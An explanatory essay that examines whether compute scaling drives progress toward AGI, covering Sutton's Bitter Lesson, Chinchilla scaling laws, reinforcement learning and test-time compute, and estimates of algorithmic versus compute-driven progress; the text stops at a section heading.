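# Does scale drive progress toward AGI, and can its missing pieces be found without large experiments?

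## What does the argument claim?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI able to learn and do the full range of mental work that people can. Researchers disagree about how to reach it, but many hold that progress comes mainly from computing power, so that bigger systems, trained on more data with more chips, will keep gaining abilities. One argument builds on this view by claiming that today's systems still lack some of the algorithms AGI needs. On this argument, those algorithms are too different from existing ideas for researchers to find by thinking alone, but costly experiments will reveal them. If that is right, when AGI arrives depends mostly on how fast companies can build data centres, the warehouses full of chips where they train AI.

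### Networks, compute and algorithms

Lehman (2025) describes AGI as AI that can match or exceed human intelligence, while some forecasters prefer an economic test, such as whether AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. The choice of definition affects what counts as a missing piece. A system might do most office work because its training covered most office work, yet be unable to learn a trade its training didn't cover. Such a system might lack nothing by the economic test but would still lack much of what a test of learning requires.

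Most current work towards AGI uses neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. It takes in numbers, such as an encoding of some text, and passes them through layers of simple arithmetic to produce other numbers, such as a probability for each word that might come next. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI announced in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. Training sets the parameters, starting from random values. It runs the network on examples and computes a loss, which measures how badly the network predicted them (lower is better). A procedure called gradient descent then calculates which small change to each parameter would lower the loss, makes the changes, and moves on to the next examples. Reinforcement learning, another kind of training, uses rewards. In Lehman's account, an agent receives observations,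 such as the pixels of a video game, and responds with actions, such as moving left. Training then adjusts the agent's behaviour using feedback, such as a change in the score.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. (FLOP per second measures the speed of the hardware.) The writer Gwern Branwen, in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), gives GPT-3's training compute as 3,640 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine doing 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, so the total is about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. The research group Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is about 1,600 times as much, or a little over three orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Epoch AI also estimates that the training compute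 of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. At that rate, it grows by an order of magnitude about every 17 months.

Training is only one use of the chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) splits the largest developers' compute into research, training and inference (running finished models). Research uses compute because an AI experiment is often itself a training run. A team changes something about a network or its training, trains the network, and measures the result. An experiment is compute-intensive if each attempt takes a lot of compute.

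The word "algorithm" (a step-by-step procedure) has two uses here. A learning algorithm is the procedure people write to train a network. It has an architecture (how the layers connect), an objective (what counts as a low loss or a high reward) and an optimiser (the rule for changing the parameters). A learned algorithm is a procedure that nobody wrote but that forms inside the network during training. Gwern's example is addition. A network learning to predict text can begin by memorising sums, but internet text contains far too many to memorise, and after enough examples the simplest way to predict the answers may be to add.

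### The argument in four premises

The argument owes its short form to a comment that a user named mesaoptimizer posted in 2024 on LessWrong, an internet forum with a long-running interest in AI risk. "Scale is the key variable driving progress to AGI," mesaoptimizer wrote, and "Human ingenuity is irrelevant." Lots of people believe they hold the last piece of the puzzle. The missing pieces, mesaoptimizer increasingly expected, are "too alien for most researchers to stumble upon just by thinking about things" without compute-intensive experiments. (The phrase links to a dialogue about making sense of an alien computer.)

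That is nearly all of it. mesaoptimizer offered the comment as an overview and disclaimed the time to write out a detailed case, so any list of premises is a reconstruction. This one stays close to the wording:

1. Compute has driven progress in AI and will go on doing so.
2. Current systems still lack some pieces that AGI needs.
3. Researchers would not come upon those pieces by thought alone.
4. Large experiments can find the pieces anyway.

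The conclusion is that construction, rather than ideas, sets the pace. In a comment, mesaoptimizer expected further scaling to need ever larger data centres and a great deal of power, and thought humanity had a poor record with megaprojects. If AGI requires data centres the size of cities, mesaoptimizer guessed that they will take twice the planned time and resources and deliver 80% of the planned capacity. The comment's rough calculation gives 14 years or more.

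If premise 2 is false and nothing is missing, data centre construction would still determine the pace of progress, because most of the remaining work would be enlarging existing systems. The conclusion is most vulnerable to premise 3 being false. If even one person could work out the missing pieces with pen, paper and a few small test runs, AGI might arrive well before the planned data centres are built. If premise 3 holds but premise 4 fails, nobody finds the missing pieces, and more data centres only produce better versions of what already exists.

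The word "most" in "most researchers" therefore matters more than it seems. The essay *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* describes a "conceptual AGI" view, on which people first make AGI by combining a set of significant ideas about intelligence, such as gradient descent, search, probability distributions and universal computation. On that view, finding more such ideas depends largely on "great natural philosophers", and many insights have to wait for earlier ones. Someone who believes this can agree with mesaoptimizer that the typical researcher will think of nothing useful. They would disagree about the exceptional few, and the comment offers no argument about them.

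Premise 1 also has a weaker form, that compute has mattered more than anything else, and a stronger one, that clever people are "irrelevant". Few accounts of the field support the stronger form. The International AI Safety Report 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, attributes the rapid advance to better algorithms and better data as well as to more compute. Even Gwern, a committed believer in scale, leaves some room for people. *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022) credits the improvement in deep learning (the use of many-layered neural networks) almost entirely to "hardware and making better use of hardware", and making better use of hardware can take a good deal of ingenuity. But the argument doesn't need the stronger form. It needs compute to be the scarce input that everybody waits for, which could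 be true even if clever people were indispensable, as long as there were enough of them.

*AI-GAs* (2019), a paper by the AI researcher Jeff Clune, gives an older and more detailed version of Premise 2. It lists building blocks that researchers had proposed for intelligent machines: external memory, intrinsic motivation (a drive to explore without outside reward), remedies for catastrophic forgetting (the loss of old skills while learning new ones), and many others. Clune stresses that the list is far from complete. He asks how long it will take to identify the right variant of each block, how many essential blocks have yet to be invented, and how long it will take to discover them all. Nobody had the answers in 2019, and mesaoptimizer does not supply them in the comment, which names no missing piece and gives no count.

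### Who, or what, finds the missing pieces?

Premise 4 has two quite different readings.

On what can be called the recognition reading, researchers run costly experiments, see that something works, and understand at least enough to keep it. Compute supplies evidence that thought could not. Gwern's 2022 essay has a case of roughly this kind. Rereading old papers, Gwern found some that had been on to the right thing, such as training a single model on several kinds of data at once, but whose authors lacked the data and compute to make it stick. Tweaks to a more conventional network then overtook them. The idea existed, and the experiment that would have shown its worth was out of reach. (This also shows a limit of the case as support for the whole argument, because somebody had thought of the idea beforehand.)

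On the growth reading, training itself produces the missing piece inside a network, as a learned algorithm, and nobody ever has to understand it. The standard example is GPT-3, which was trained to predict the next word of internet text. It could nevertheless pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, and Gwern points out that OpenAI had not designed it to do so. Gwern also quotes Matthew Botvinick, a researcher at the AI company DeepMind, who said "You can't stop it" about a similar effect in networks with a memory. When these networks were trained by reinforcement learning on a series of related tasks, they developed their own way of learning, whichever architecture the team used.

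The comment supports both readings. Its phrase about what researchers can "stumble upon" with experiments suggests recognition. A few lines later, however, mesaoptimizer describes growth, asking how much "optimization power" a search process would need to hit on a neural network, "or more accurately, an algorithm", just general enough to start improving itself. The ambiguity came up in the thread, where one reader objected that the linked dialogue was in tension with the claim, or at best irrelevant to it. Another replied that mesaoptimizer probably meant that people would "brute-force the AI into finding/growing those missing pieces" with more compute, and had linked the dialogue to show how hard it would be to find them by thinking.

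The two readings require different evidence. If researchers must recognise the piece, it has to be too strange for anyone to propose, yet familiar enough for someone to notice in the results. Someone must also choose which experiments to run, so ingenuity is still needed. If training grows the piece, its strangeness is no obstacle, because gradient descent works whether or not anyone understands the result. But the learning algorithm must be able to produce the piece at an affordable scale. Suppose AGI needs a network that keeps changing its own parameters while in use. Ordinary training, followed by use with fixed parameters, will not supply that, however large the run. It might supply a substitute, as GPT-3's learning from its prompt suggests, but the substitute would have to be good enough.

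### Strong and weak scaling hypotheses

The same split runs through the older debate about scale. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, written just after GPT-3 appeared, Gwern distinguishes two positions.

The strong scaling hypothesis is that once researchers have a scalable architecture, one they can apply fairly uniformly to many kinds of problem, they can simply train ever larger networks. On this view, more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the tasks and data. Gwern compares this with the human brain, which looks much like a scaled-up primate brain, and says that leading figures at OpenAI believe the hypothesis.

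The weak scaling hypothesis is that AGI needs further algorithms, and that compute matters largely because it helps people find and run them. Gwern coined the phrase to describe DeepMind's approach as it looked from outside in 2020. In this description, researchers replicate a mammalian brain module by module. Each module may be enormous and may improve with scale, but people still have to invent and tune it. On this view, compute is "a more powerful tool with which to hunt for the right algorithms".

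mesaoptimizer's argument, for all its emphasis on scale, is a form of the weak hypothesis. Under the strong one researchers already have the learning algorithm they need, nothing remains for them to discover, and there would be no reason to worry about whether they could think of it. Premises 2, 3 and 4 all presuppose that something is still to be found. Where mesaoptimizer departs from Gwern's DeepMind is in who does the inventing. DeepMind's researchers looked to neuroscience for the design of the next module, which assumes that people can understand a piece before they build it. Premise 3 rules that out for most of them.

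The growth reading brings the argument closer to the strong scaling hypothesis. If ordinary training of a larger network on more data is enough to grow every missing piece, then the pieces are missing only in the sense that current networks are too small, and a believer in strong scaling would agree with the whole argument. The argument would remain distinct if the search also varied the architecture or the objective, but the comment mentions a "search process" without saying what it would vary.

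In a blog post on AI timelines, Alex Irpan (2024) contrasts two hypotheses. The first is that scaling is enough for AGI. The second is that scaling will reach its limits short of AGI, after which the field will need new ideas far from current methods, and finding them "will take a while". mesaoptimizer's argument is an odd mix of the two, because mesaoptimizer thinks the missing parts lie far from what researchers now have in mind but still recommends scaling as the way to find them.

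### "The Bitter Lesson"

Much of the confidence behind premise 1 goes back to a short essay by Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use computation are the most effective in the end, "and by a large margin", because computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers plan as if their computing power will stay fixed, which would make building in human knowledge one of the few ways to improve performance. But over a period slightly longer than a typical project, far more computation becomes available, and the built-in knowledge becomes a hindrance.

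Sutton's evidence comes from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The methods that defeated the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to use human understanding of the game. Twenty years later, search combined with learning from self-play succeeded in Go. In a speech recognition competition sponsored in the 1970s by DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, statistical methods that did much more computation beat methods that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Computer vision programs used to look for edges and "generalized cylinders". Modern networks use only convolution (the same small filter, passed over the whole image) and certain kinds of invariance, and they perform much better.

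In these cases, Sutton objects to using human ingenuity to write what people know about chess or speech into the machine. His essay does not imply that human ingenuity is irrelevant, since people also invented search and learning, and a field with unlimited chips but no learning algorithm would have made no progress. Sutton also does not claim that the methods of 2019 only needed to be scaled up.

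The essay's second lesson is closer to premise 3. Sutton writes that the contents of minds are "irredeemably complex", and that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects or other agents. They should build in only the "meta-methods" that can find and capture this complexity. Good approximations are necessary, but "the search for them should be by our methods, not by us". This is close to the growth reading, and it gives a reason to expect that learned algorithms will be too intricate for anyone to write down in advance. It gives no reason to expect the same of learning algorithms, which are the meta-methods that Sutton assumes researchers will supply. Whether the essay supports premise 3 therefore depends on which kind of algorithm is missing.

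People who accept the lesson still draw opposite conclusions from it. In Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, stands by a document he wrote in 2017, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", and calls it basically the same idea as Sutton's. He thinks clever new techniques do not matter very much and about seven things do. Three are raw compute, the quantity of data and the length of training. The others are the quality and range of the data, an objective that can keep scaling, and two items concerning numerical stability. This is about as close as a prominent developer comes to mesaoptimizer's first premise, but the list still includes things that somebody had to devise, especially the objective.

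Sutton is less sure that language models fit the lesson. In *Richard Sutton* (2025), an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton agreed that the models use massive computation but said they also rely on lots of human knowledge, put in through the text people have written. Sutton expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would be one more instance of the lesson. Sutton also called the lesson an observation about one 70-year period that need not hold for the next 70, so the most cited source for premise 1 does not guarantee its "will go on doing so". Sutton disagrees with premise 3, arguing that today's methods contain nothing that makes a network generalise well and that the field needs algorithms that do. Sutton said of how intelligence works that researchers "will figure it out eventually."

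## Why does training with more compute make a model more capable?

Sutton's lesson describes a pattern in the history of AI but doesn't explain why extra compute makes a system more capable. Part of the answer for language models is that more compute lowers a model's loss. Researchers have measured this effect, and a short formula predicts its size fairly well. The link from lower loss to new abilities is harder to establish, and premise 1 depends on it.

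### Next-word prediction

Developers first split the training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in the text, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that came next. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, one half gives 0.69, and one in a hundred gives 4.6. Researchers report the average loss over a large amount of text. Developers call this first stage of training "pretraining" because they usually train the model further afterwards.

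The training text already contains the answers, so nobody has to label it, and developers can use as much text and compute as they can get.

### The Chinchilla scaling law

More pretraining compute allows a bigger network, more training text, or both. Each token takes about six operations per parameter, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. With N parameters and D tokens, the training compute C is therefore about 6ND, so for a fixed C, a bigger network must train on less text.

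To find the best trade, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They then fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts loss from the size of the model and the amount of data:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

The published constants for the loss formula E + A/N^a + B/D^b are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the penalty for limited network size (N), and the third is the penalty for a limited amount of training text (D). A tenfold increase in N cuts the second term to 46% of its value, and a tenfold increase in D cuts the third to 52%.

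*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives that the best ratio of tokens to parameters hardly changes with the compute budget, because a and b are similar. With ten times the compute, the network should be about 3.2 times as large (the square root of ten) and train on about 3.2 times as much text. Under an earlier scaling law, from 2020, most of any extra compute went toward a larger network. DeepMind's Gopher, for example, had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens of text. Hoffmann and colleagues used the same compute to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter.

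For Chinchilla, the second term of the formula is 0.083 and the third is 0.163, so the predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. With ten times the compute, split evenly between model size and training data, the two terms shrink to 0.056 and 0.118, and the predicted loss falls to about 1.86.

These constants turned out to be slightly wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the data points from a published graph and refitted the formula, getting E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658. The original constants were off partly because they had been rounded (b was 0.2849 before rounding) and partly because the fitting program stopped too early, which the original team confirmed. They implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which conflicted with Chinchilla itself and with the team's two other methods, while the new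 constants imply about 20. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) made a separate fit to different web text and found that the best use of Gopher's compute was a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.37 trillion tokens, which is almost exactly Chinchilla.

Continuing the example with both sets of constants gives:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Loss, published constants | Loss, refit |
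|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10²³ | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.86 | 1.92 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁶ | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 1.78 | 1.86 |

The last row uses slightly more compute than Grok 4 and far more than any run in the fit, so it is less reliable than the first row. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the Chinchilla formula matches the runs it was fitted to well, but its predictions get worse as the gap in compute from those runs grows. Developers also depart from the formula on purpose. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but a smaller model with far more training is cheaper to run.

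### What a small drop in loss means

A fall in loss from 1.94 to 1.86 means that the typical probability of the right token (the geometric mean) rises from about 14.4% to 15.5%. Chinchilla and Gopher show that a drop this small can accompany a clear gain in test scores. By the published constants, Gopher's predicted loss is 1.99, only 0.06 above Chinchilla's (0.03 by the refit). Yet on MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, Hoffmann and colleagues report 67.6% for Chinchilla and 60.0% for Gopher. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four. A better optimiser accounts for some of this, but the two models differed mainly in how they divided the same compute.

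The loss doesn't predict which abilities will improve. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18 (39%). On the others, as the loss fell, scores either fell too, went up and down, showed no trend, were too noisy to interpret, or jumped suddenly. Changing the text used to measure the loss could also reverse which of two training sets looked better.

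Benchmark scores are hard to predict partly because a benchmark (a standard test) combines many questions, each with its own trend. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) describes how the overall curve therefore depends heavily on which questions are in the test. Loss tracks capability more closely when developers keep the training data the same. The review *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that the relation then holds across changes in scale, architecture, and even how the text is split into tokens.

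This supports premise 1 in a limited form. Training with more compute reliably lowers the loss, and a lower loss usually brings better scores, but nobody can use the formula to predict the loss at which a particular missing piece will appear.

### The pretraining thesis

One explanation, which Gwern calls the pretraining thesis, is that predicting the next word well eventually requires something like intelligence. What people write depends on logic, causality and history, so once a model has learned every easier pattern, it can only improve further by learning those too.

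Gwern explains this by describing what a model learns as its loss, measured in bits per character, falls. Each extra bit means the model assigned half as much probability to the correct character. A model that guesses at random has a loss of 8 bits. Learning how often each letter and space occurs lowers the loss to about 5, and learning which words exist and how punctuation and plurals work lowers it to 3 or 4. Learning which words occur together, such as "Jefferson" and "Washington", brings it just below 3. At around 2 bits, sentences begin to make sense. Between 1 and 2, samples sound human for a few sentences but then contradict themselves, for example by describing someone as dead who was alive earlier in the text.

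By then the remaining mistakes are rare and barely affect the average. A model that picks "he" or "she" at random after the name Janelle does less than 0.02 bits per character worse than one that always gets it right. Writing that ice cream in a freezer will melt raises the loss even less. But people score about 0.7 bits per character by Gwern's figures, and the thesis is that the gap between the model and people consists of mistakes like these, in common sense, causality, and keeping track of what each of a dozen schemers at a dinner is planning. If so, the last small drops in loss are the most valuable.

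Some small-scale evidence suggests that prediction can produce this kind of understanding. *Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a network only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They gave it neither the rules nor a board, yet they could reconstruct the state of the board from the network's internal workings.

Before GPT-3, Gwern was never convinced that a model could learn to reason by predicting the next word, and compared the idea to a magic trick. Theorists already had algorithms that could solve any problem if run on a computer bigger than the universe, and next-word prediction might have been just as impractical. Reasoning might leave such a faint trace in text that learning it would take more text than exists. The networks might have to be impossibly large, or their architecture might be unable to handle abstraction at any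 size. Or a model might keep lowering its loss by absorbing more facts without ever learning to reason. GPT-3 persuaded Gwern that the approach worked, but Gwern didn't know what a model with a still lower loss would learn, and knew of nobody who did.

The worry about facts remains serious. In Patel's essay, a debate between two invented characters, the sceptic says that models already beat humans at predicting the next token. A rough conversion fits this. At about four characters per token, Chinchilla's loss of 1.94 is about 0.7 bits per character, which matches Gwern's figure for people (though for different text), yet nobody considers Chinchilla an AGI. A model that has memorised far more names, dates and quotations than any person can match a person's average while reasoning much worse. Strictly, the thesis requires a model to predict every string of text as well as a person does, and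 a formula for the average loss doesn't guarantee that.

### Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers

Pretraining teaches a model to imitate text. Reinforcement learning can teach it to give correct answers if a program can check them, as with sums or code that has to pass tests.

The usual method starts from a pretrained model, gives it a problem and has it write a group of attempts, often 16. The checker scores each attempt 1 or 0. Training compares each score with the group's average, then makes the tokens in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. If all 16 attempts fail, none is above average and the model learns nothing from the problem. An untrained network would almost never solve a maths problem by luck, so pretraining has to come first. The believer in Patel's debate says progress then builds on itself, as a model that succeeds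 once in 100 tries soon succeeds 10 times, then 90, and can move on to harder problems.

The largest public measurement of the returns comes from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour). They fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of maths problems that a model solves:

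pass rate = start + (ceiling − start) / (1 + (M/C)ᵏ)

C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, M is the compute at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and k sets how steep the curve is. For a model with 8 billion parameters, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted performance over the next 50,000. More compute moved the model towards a ceiling set by engineering decisions. For example, using more precise numbers in the network's final layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. This counts against the claim that human ingenuity is irrelevant.

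Work from 2026 often reports a straight line instead, where each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports such gains for a commercial model on its training tasks, and smooth improvement on tasks it had not trained on. The two shapes are hard to tell apart because the middle of an S-curve is nearly straight. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both shapes to the first 200 steps of two training runs, then continued the runs to step 350, at nearly twice the compute. The run that used only maths problems stayed closer to the straight line, while the one that mixed maths and code bent towards a ceiling. Predictions were less reliable for coding and planning tests than for maths.

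Pretraining also affects how much a model gains from reinforcement learning. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied this in chess, where a program can check every move. They pretrained models with up to a billion parameters on human games, then used reinforcement learning to train them on puzzles. A lower pretraining loss predicted a better score after reinforcement learning, with a rank correlation of 0.93 that rose to 0.99 at the highest compute (1 would be a perfect match in order). A billion-parameter language model showed a similar pattern in maths. For one small chess model, the best share of compute to use for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew.

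On the growth reading of premise 4, training itself produces the missing piece, so it matters whether reinforcement learning creates abilities or only strengthens existing ones. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes a prominent view that it mostly strengthens them, based on evidence that the original model often catches up with the trained one if it gets enough attempts at each problem. Cheng and colleagues saw this in maths, where training usually improved first attempts but reduced the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. On a puzzle called BoxNet, which the original model rarely solved, training raised first-attempt success from 3.8% to 9.9% and the share solved at least once from 34% to 51%. There, 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy missing from the original model's 16 attempts at the same question.

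That does not prove the strategies were new. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that training can widen the range of problems a model solves just by making very rare strategies common. Shen and colleagues observed something similar on hard chess puzzles, where training promoted correct moves that had started with a probability below 5%, but also reinforced wrong ones. On this evidence, a model probably has to acquire at least a trace of a missing piece in pretraining before reinforcement learning can strengthen it. Many rounds of reinforcement learning could still improve the model greatly, since each round lets it occasionally solve harder problems.

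### Longer reasoning at run time

A trained model uses compute for every token it writes, because each token takes another pass through the network. A model that writes out intermediate steps therefore uses more compute on a problem and can build on earlier results. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) distinguishes three ways to use the extra compute. The model can write one longer chain of reasoning, make many complete attempts from which a vote or a checker picks an answer, or search by scoring unfinished solutions and extending the promising ones.

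Recent systems perform substantially better when they can use more tokens. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, found that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering tests by about 25%. Allowing up to 5 million tokens improved performance on maths and academic questions by about 22%. In simulated cyberattacks, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. Better models also achieved more with the same limit. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps of a 32-step attack on a company network, while Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8.

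Older and smaller models stop benefiting from more reasoning much sooner. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested two open models with 32 billion parameters on competition maths, and their accuracy peaked at about 12,000 tokens and then fell. Extra reasoning may also stop helping sooner in a single chain of reasoning than in a long task on a computer, where each action brings back new information.

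Run-time compute can replace some training compute, but cutting training compute by a factor of 10 requires about 25 times as much run-time compute, according to *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI also found that performance levelled off past a certain number of tokens in every period it examined, and that models with more training scored higher at any given level of run-time compute. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026) warns that longer tasks need more tokens anyway, just as they take a person more hours, so heavy token use on them does not necessarily mean that extra thinking made the model more capable.

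In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord uses OpenAI's published results to estimate that matching the gain from 100 times more run-time compute typically takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. He concludes that developers could make such large increases only because they started from a very low base, and that most further gains will come from longer and more expensive reasoning. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that his central estimate rests on two panels of a single OpenAI chart, so the true returns to reinforcement learning may be higher. It also estimates that the cost of running a model at a given level of capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year.

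It is undisputed that reinforcement learning started with little compute compared with pretraining. Khatri and colleagues put the figure for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a well-known model, at 3.75% of its pretraining compute. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* (2025) projected that tenfold increases in reinforcement learning compute every few months would end once this training used a large part of developers' compute. After that, it could grow only as fast as their total compute, which was growing about fourfold a year at the time.

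### Diminishing returns and the supply of text

Under the Chinchilla formula, each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the remaining loss above E. The drops in the worked example are 0.07, 0.05 and 0.04, and each takes ten times as much compute as the one before. Whether abilities also show diminishing returns depends on what the model learns with each drop. If Gwern's thesis is right, the later, smaller drops improve abilities more than the earlier ones.

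E limits how well a model can predict text, and only indirectly limits its ability. Nobody can predict which name a novelist will choose for a character, and failing to do so doesn't show a lack of ability. It is uncertain how much further loss can fall before it reaches E. Chinchilla's predicted loss is 0.25 above E using the published constants, but only 0.16 above it using the refit. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, such as well-posed maths problems, avoids the limit set by E because these tasks have right answers.

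A shortage of text would also limit how far the loss can fall. If D stopped at 14 trillion tokens, the third term of the formula would stop shrinking, and even an infinitely large network would have a loss of 1.78 by the published constants, or 1.85 by the refit. Larger models need much more text. Hoffmann and colleagues calculated that a model with 1 trillion parameters would be best trained on 21.2 trillion tokens, and one with 10 trillion parameters on 216 trillion. They fitted the law to models that saw each piece of text at most once, so it doesn't predict how much training on the same text again would help.

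In December 2023, the sceptic in Patel's debate expected high-quality text to run out within a year. The sceptic also guessed that an AI able to write a scientific paper would need 10³⁵ FLOP of training and 100,000 times more data than seemed available. Progress continued after that year, and in April 2026 Meta was still reporting gains from pretraining and developing larger models. The sceptic based the second estimate on a loose extrapolation of scaling curves and assumed that the ability would have to come entirely from pretraining on text.

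One response to the shortage is synthetic data, which is text that models write to train other models. Dario Amodei told Patel in 2023 that data would probably not be a blocker, partly because there are many ways to generate it. By 2026 researchers routinely used synthetic data in the later stages of training, with mixed results. Cheng and colleagues trained two models to imitate 40,000 filtered maths solutions written by a larger model. One of the two, which came from a different model family than the larger model, then got worse on every kind of task outside maths. The experiment tested only imitation in a narrow field, so it does not show whether synthetic data could replace trillions of tokens of human writing.

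Reinforcement learning is the better-supported answer to the shortage of human text. Khatri and colleagues reused about 52,000 maths problems many times, which let them train one model for 100,000 GPU-hours without any new human text. Problems with checkable answers become scarce instead. A program can mark millions of sums in a day, but there is no equally easy way to mark a business plan or the choice of a research topic. Evidence that the gains carry over to other work is also scarce. Meta reports that they do for its held-out tasks, but in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, training on maths helped with some other tasks and hurt on others, and the same maths problems often had opposite effects on two different models.

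## How much of past progress came from compute rather than new algorithms?

Scaling laws such as Chinchilla's describe the effect of adding compute while the learning algorithm stays the same. But since 2012, developers have replaced the main architecture, improved the optimiser and learned to choose better training text, all while using far more compute. According to Premise 1, most of the progress came from compute. The best-known estimate supports this, but a rougher, more recent one attributes less of the progress to compute than to algorithms. Both estimates are hard to interpret because the most valuable algorithm of the period became more valuable as compute grew.

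### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers compare algorithmic improvements with increases in compute by estimating each improvement's compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which the improvement cuts the compute needed to reach the same performance. If an old method needs 10²⁰ FLOP to reach a certain loss and a new method needs a quarter of that, the new method's gain is 4.

The factor by which a new algorithm reduces the compute needed can depend on how much compute a developer uses, so *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines the gain as a function f. If an old algorithm A uses compute C, a new algorithm B can match its performance with compute C/f(C). The improvement is scale-independent if f(C) is the same at every C, so an algorithm that halves the compute needed for a tiny network also halves it for a huge one. If f(C) changes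 with C, the improvement is scale-dependent, and a test at one size may be a poor guide to the gain at another.

A simple scaling law shows how a gain can grow. Suppose that loss falls with compute as

L = E + K/Cˢ

where K is a constant and s sets how steeply the loss falls towards its floor, E. An improvement that only lowers K saves the same factor of compute at every scale. An improvement that raises s pulls further ahead with each tenfold increase in compute, for as long as the law holds.

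### The 22,000-fold estimate

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. The estimate is based on the losses of about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023 on standard sets of text. The paper starts from the Chinchilla formula and multiplies N (parameters) and D (training tokens) by factors that grow exponentially with the publication date, so a newer model counts as if it were larger and had trained on more text than it really had. The growth rate that best fits the data is the estimate of algorithmic progress.

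Extended over 2014 to 2023, that rate gives a gain of about 22,000-fold. Actual training compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, so the two together were worth 22 billion. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for 58% of that. (Gundlach and colleagues cite the same estimate as covering 2012 to 2023, with compute growing by seven orders of magnitude.)

Ho and colleagues also used the fitted formula to divide the improvement between particular pairs of models into shares due to compute and to algorithms. The shares depend on the order in which the changes are assumed to happen, so they averaged over all the orders, a method from game theory called Shapley values. Compute accounted for 60% to 95% of the improvement. Between a 2012 recurrent network and GPT-3, for example, larger networks and more text account for 81% of the improvement and better algorithms for 19%. If the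 comparison starts from a 2018 Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, the shares are 93% and 7%.

Ho and colleagues are cautious about the 22,000-fold estimate. No comparison in their data shows a gain of even 10,000-fold, so the total comes from extending a trend. They also warn that some improvements work only at large scale and that others stop mattering there. Because better algorithms and larger compute budgets arrived together, it is hard to separate their effects statistically.

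### Differences between developers

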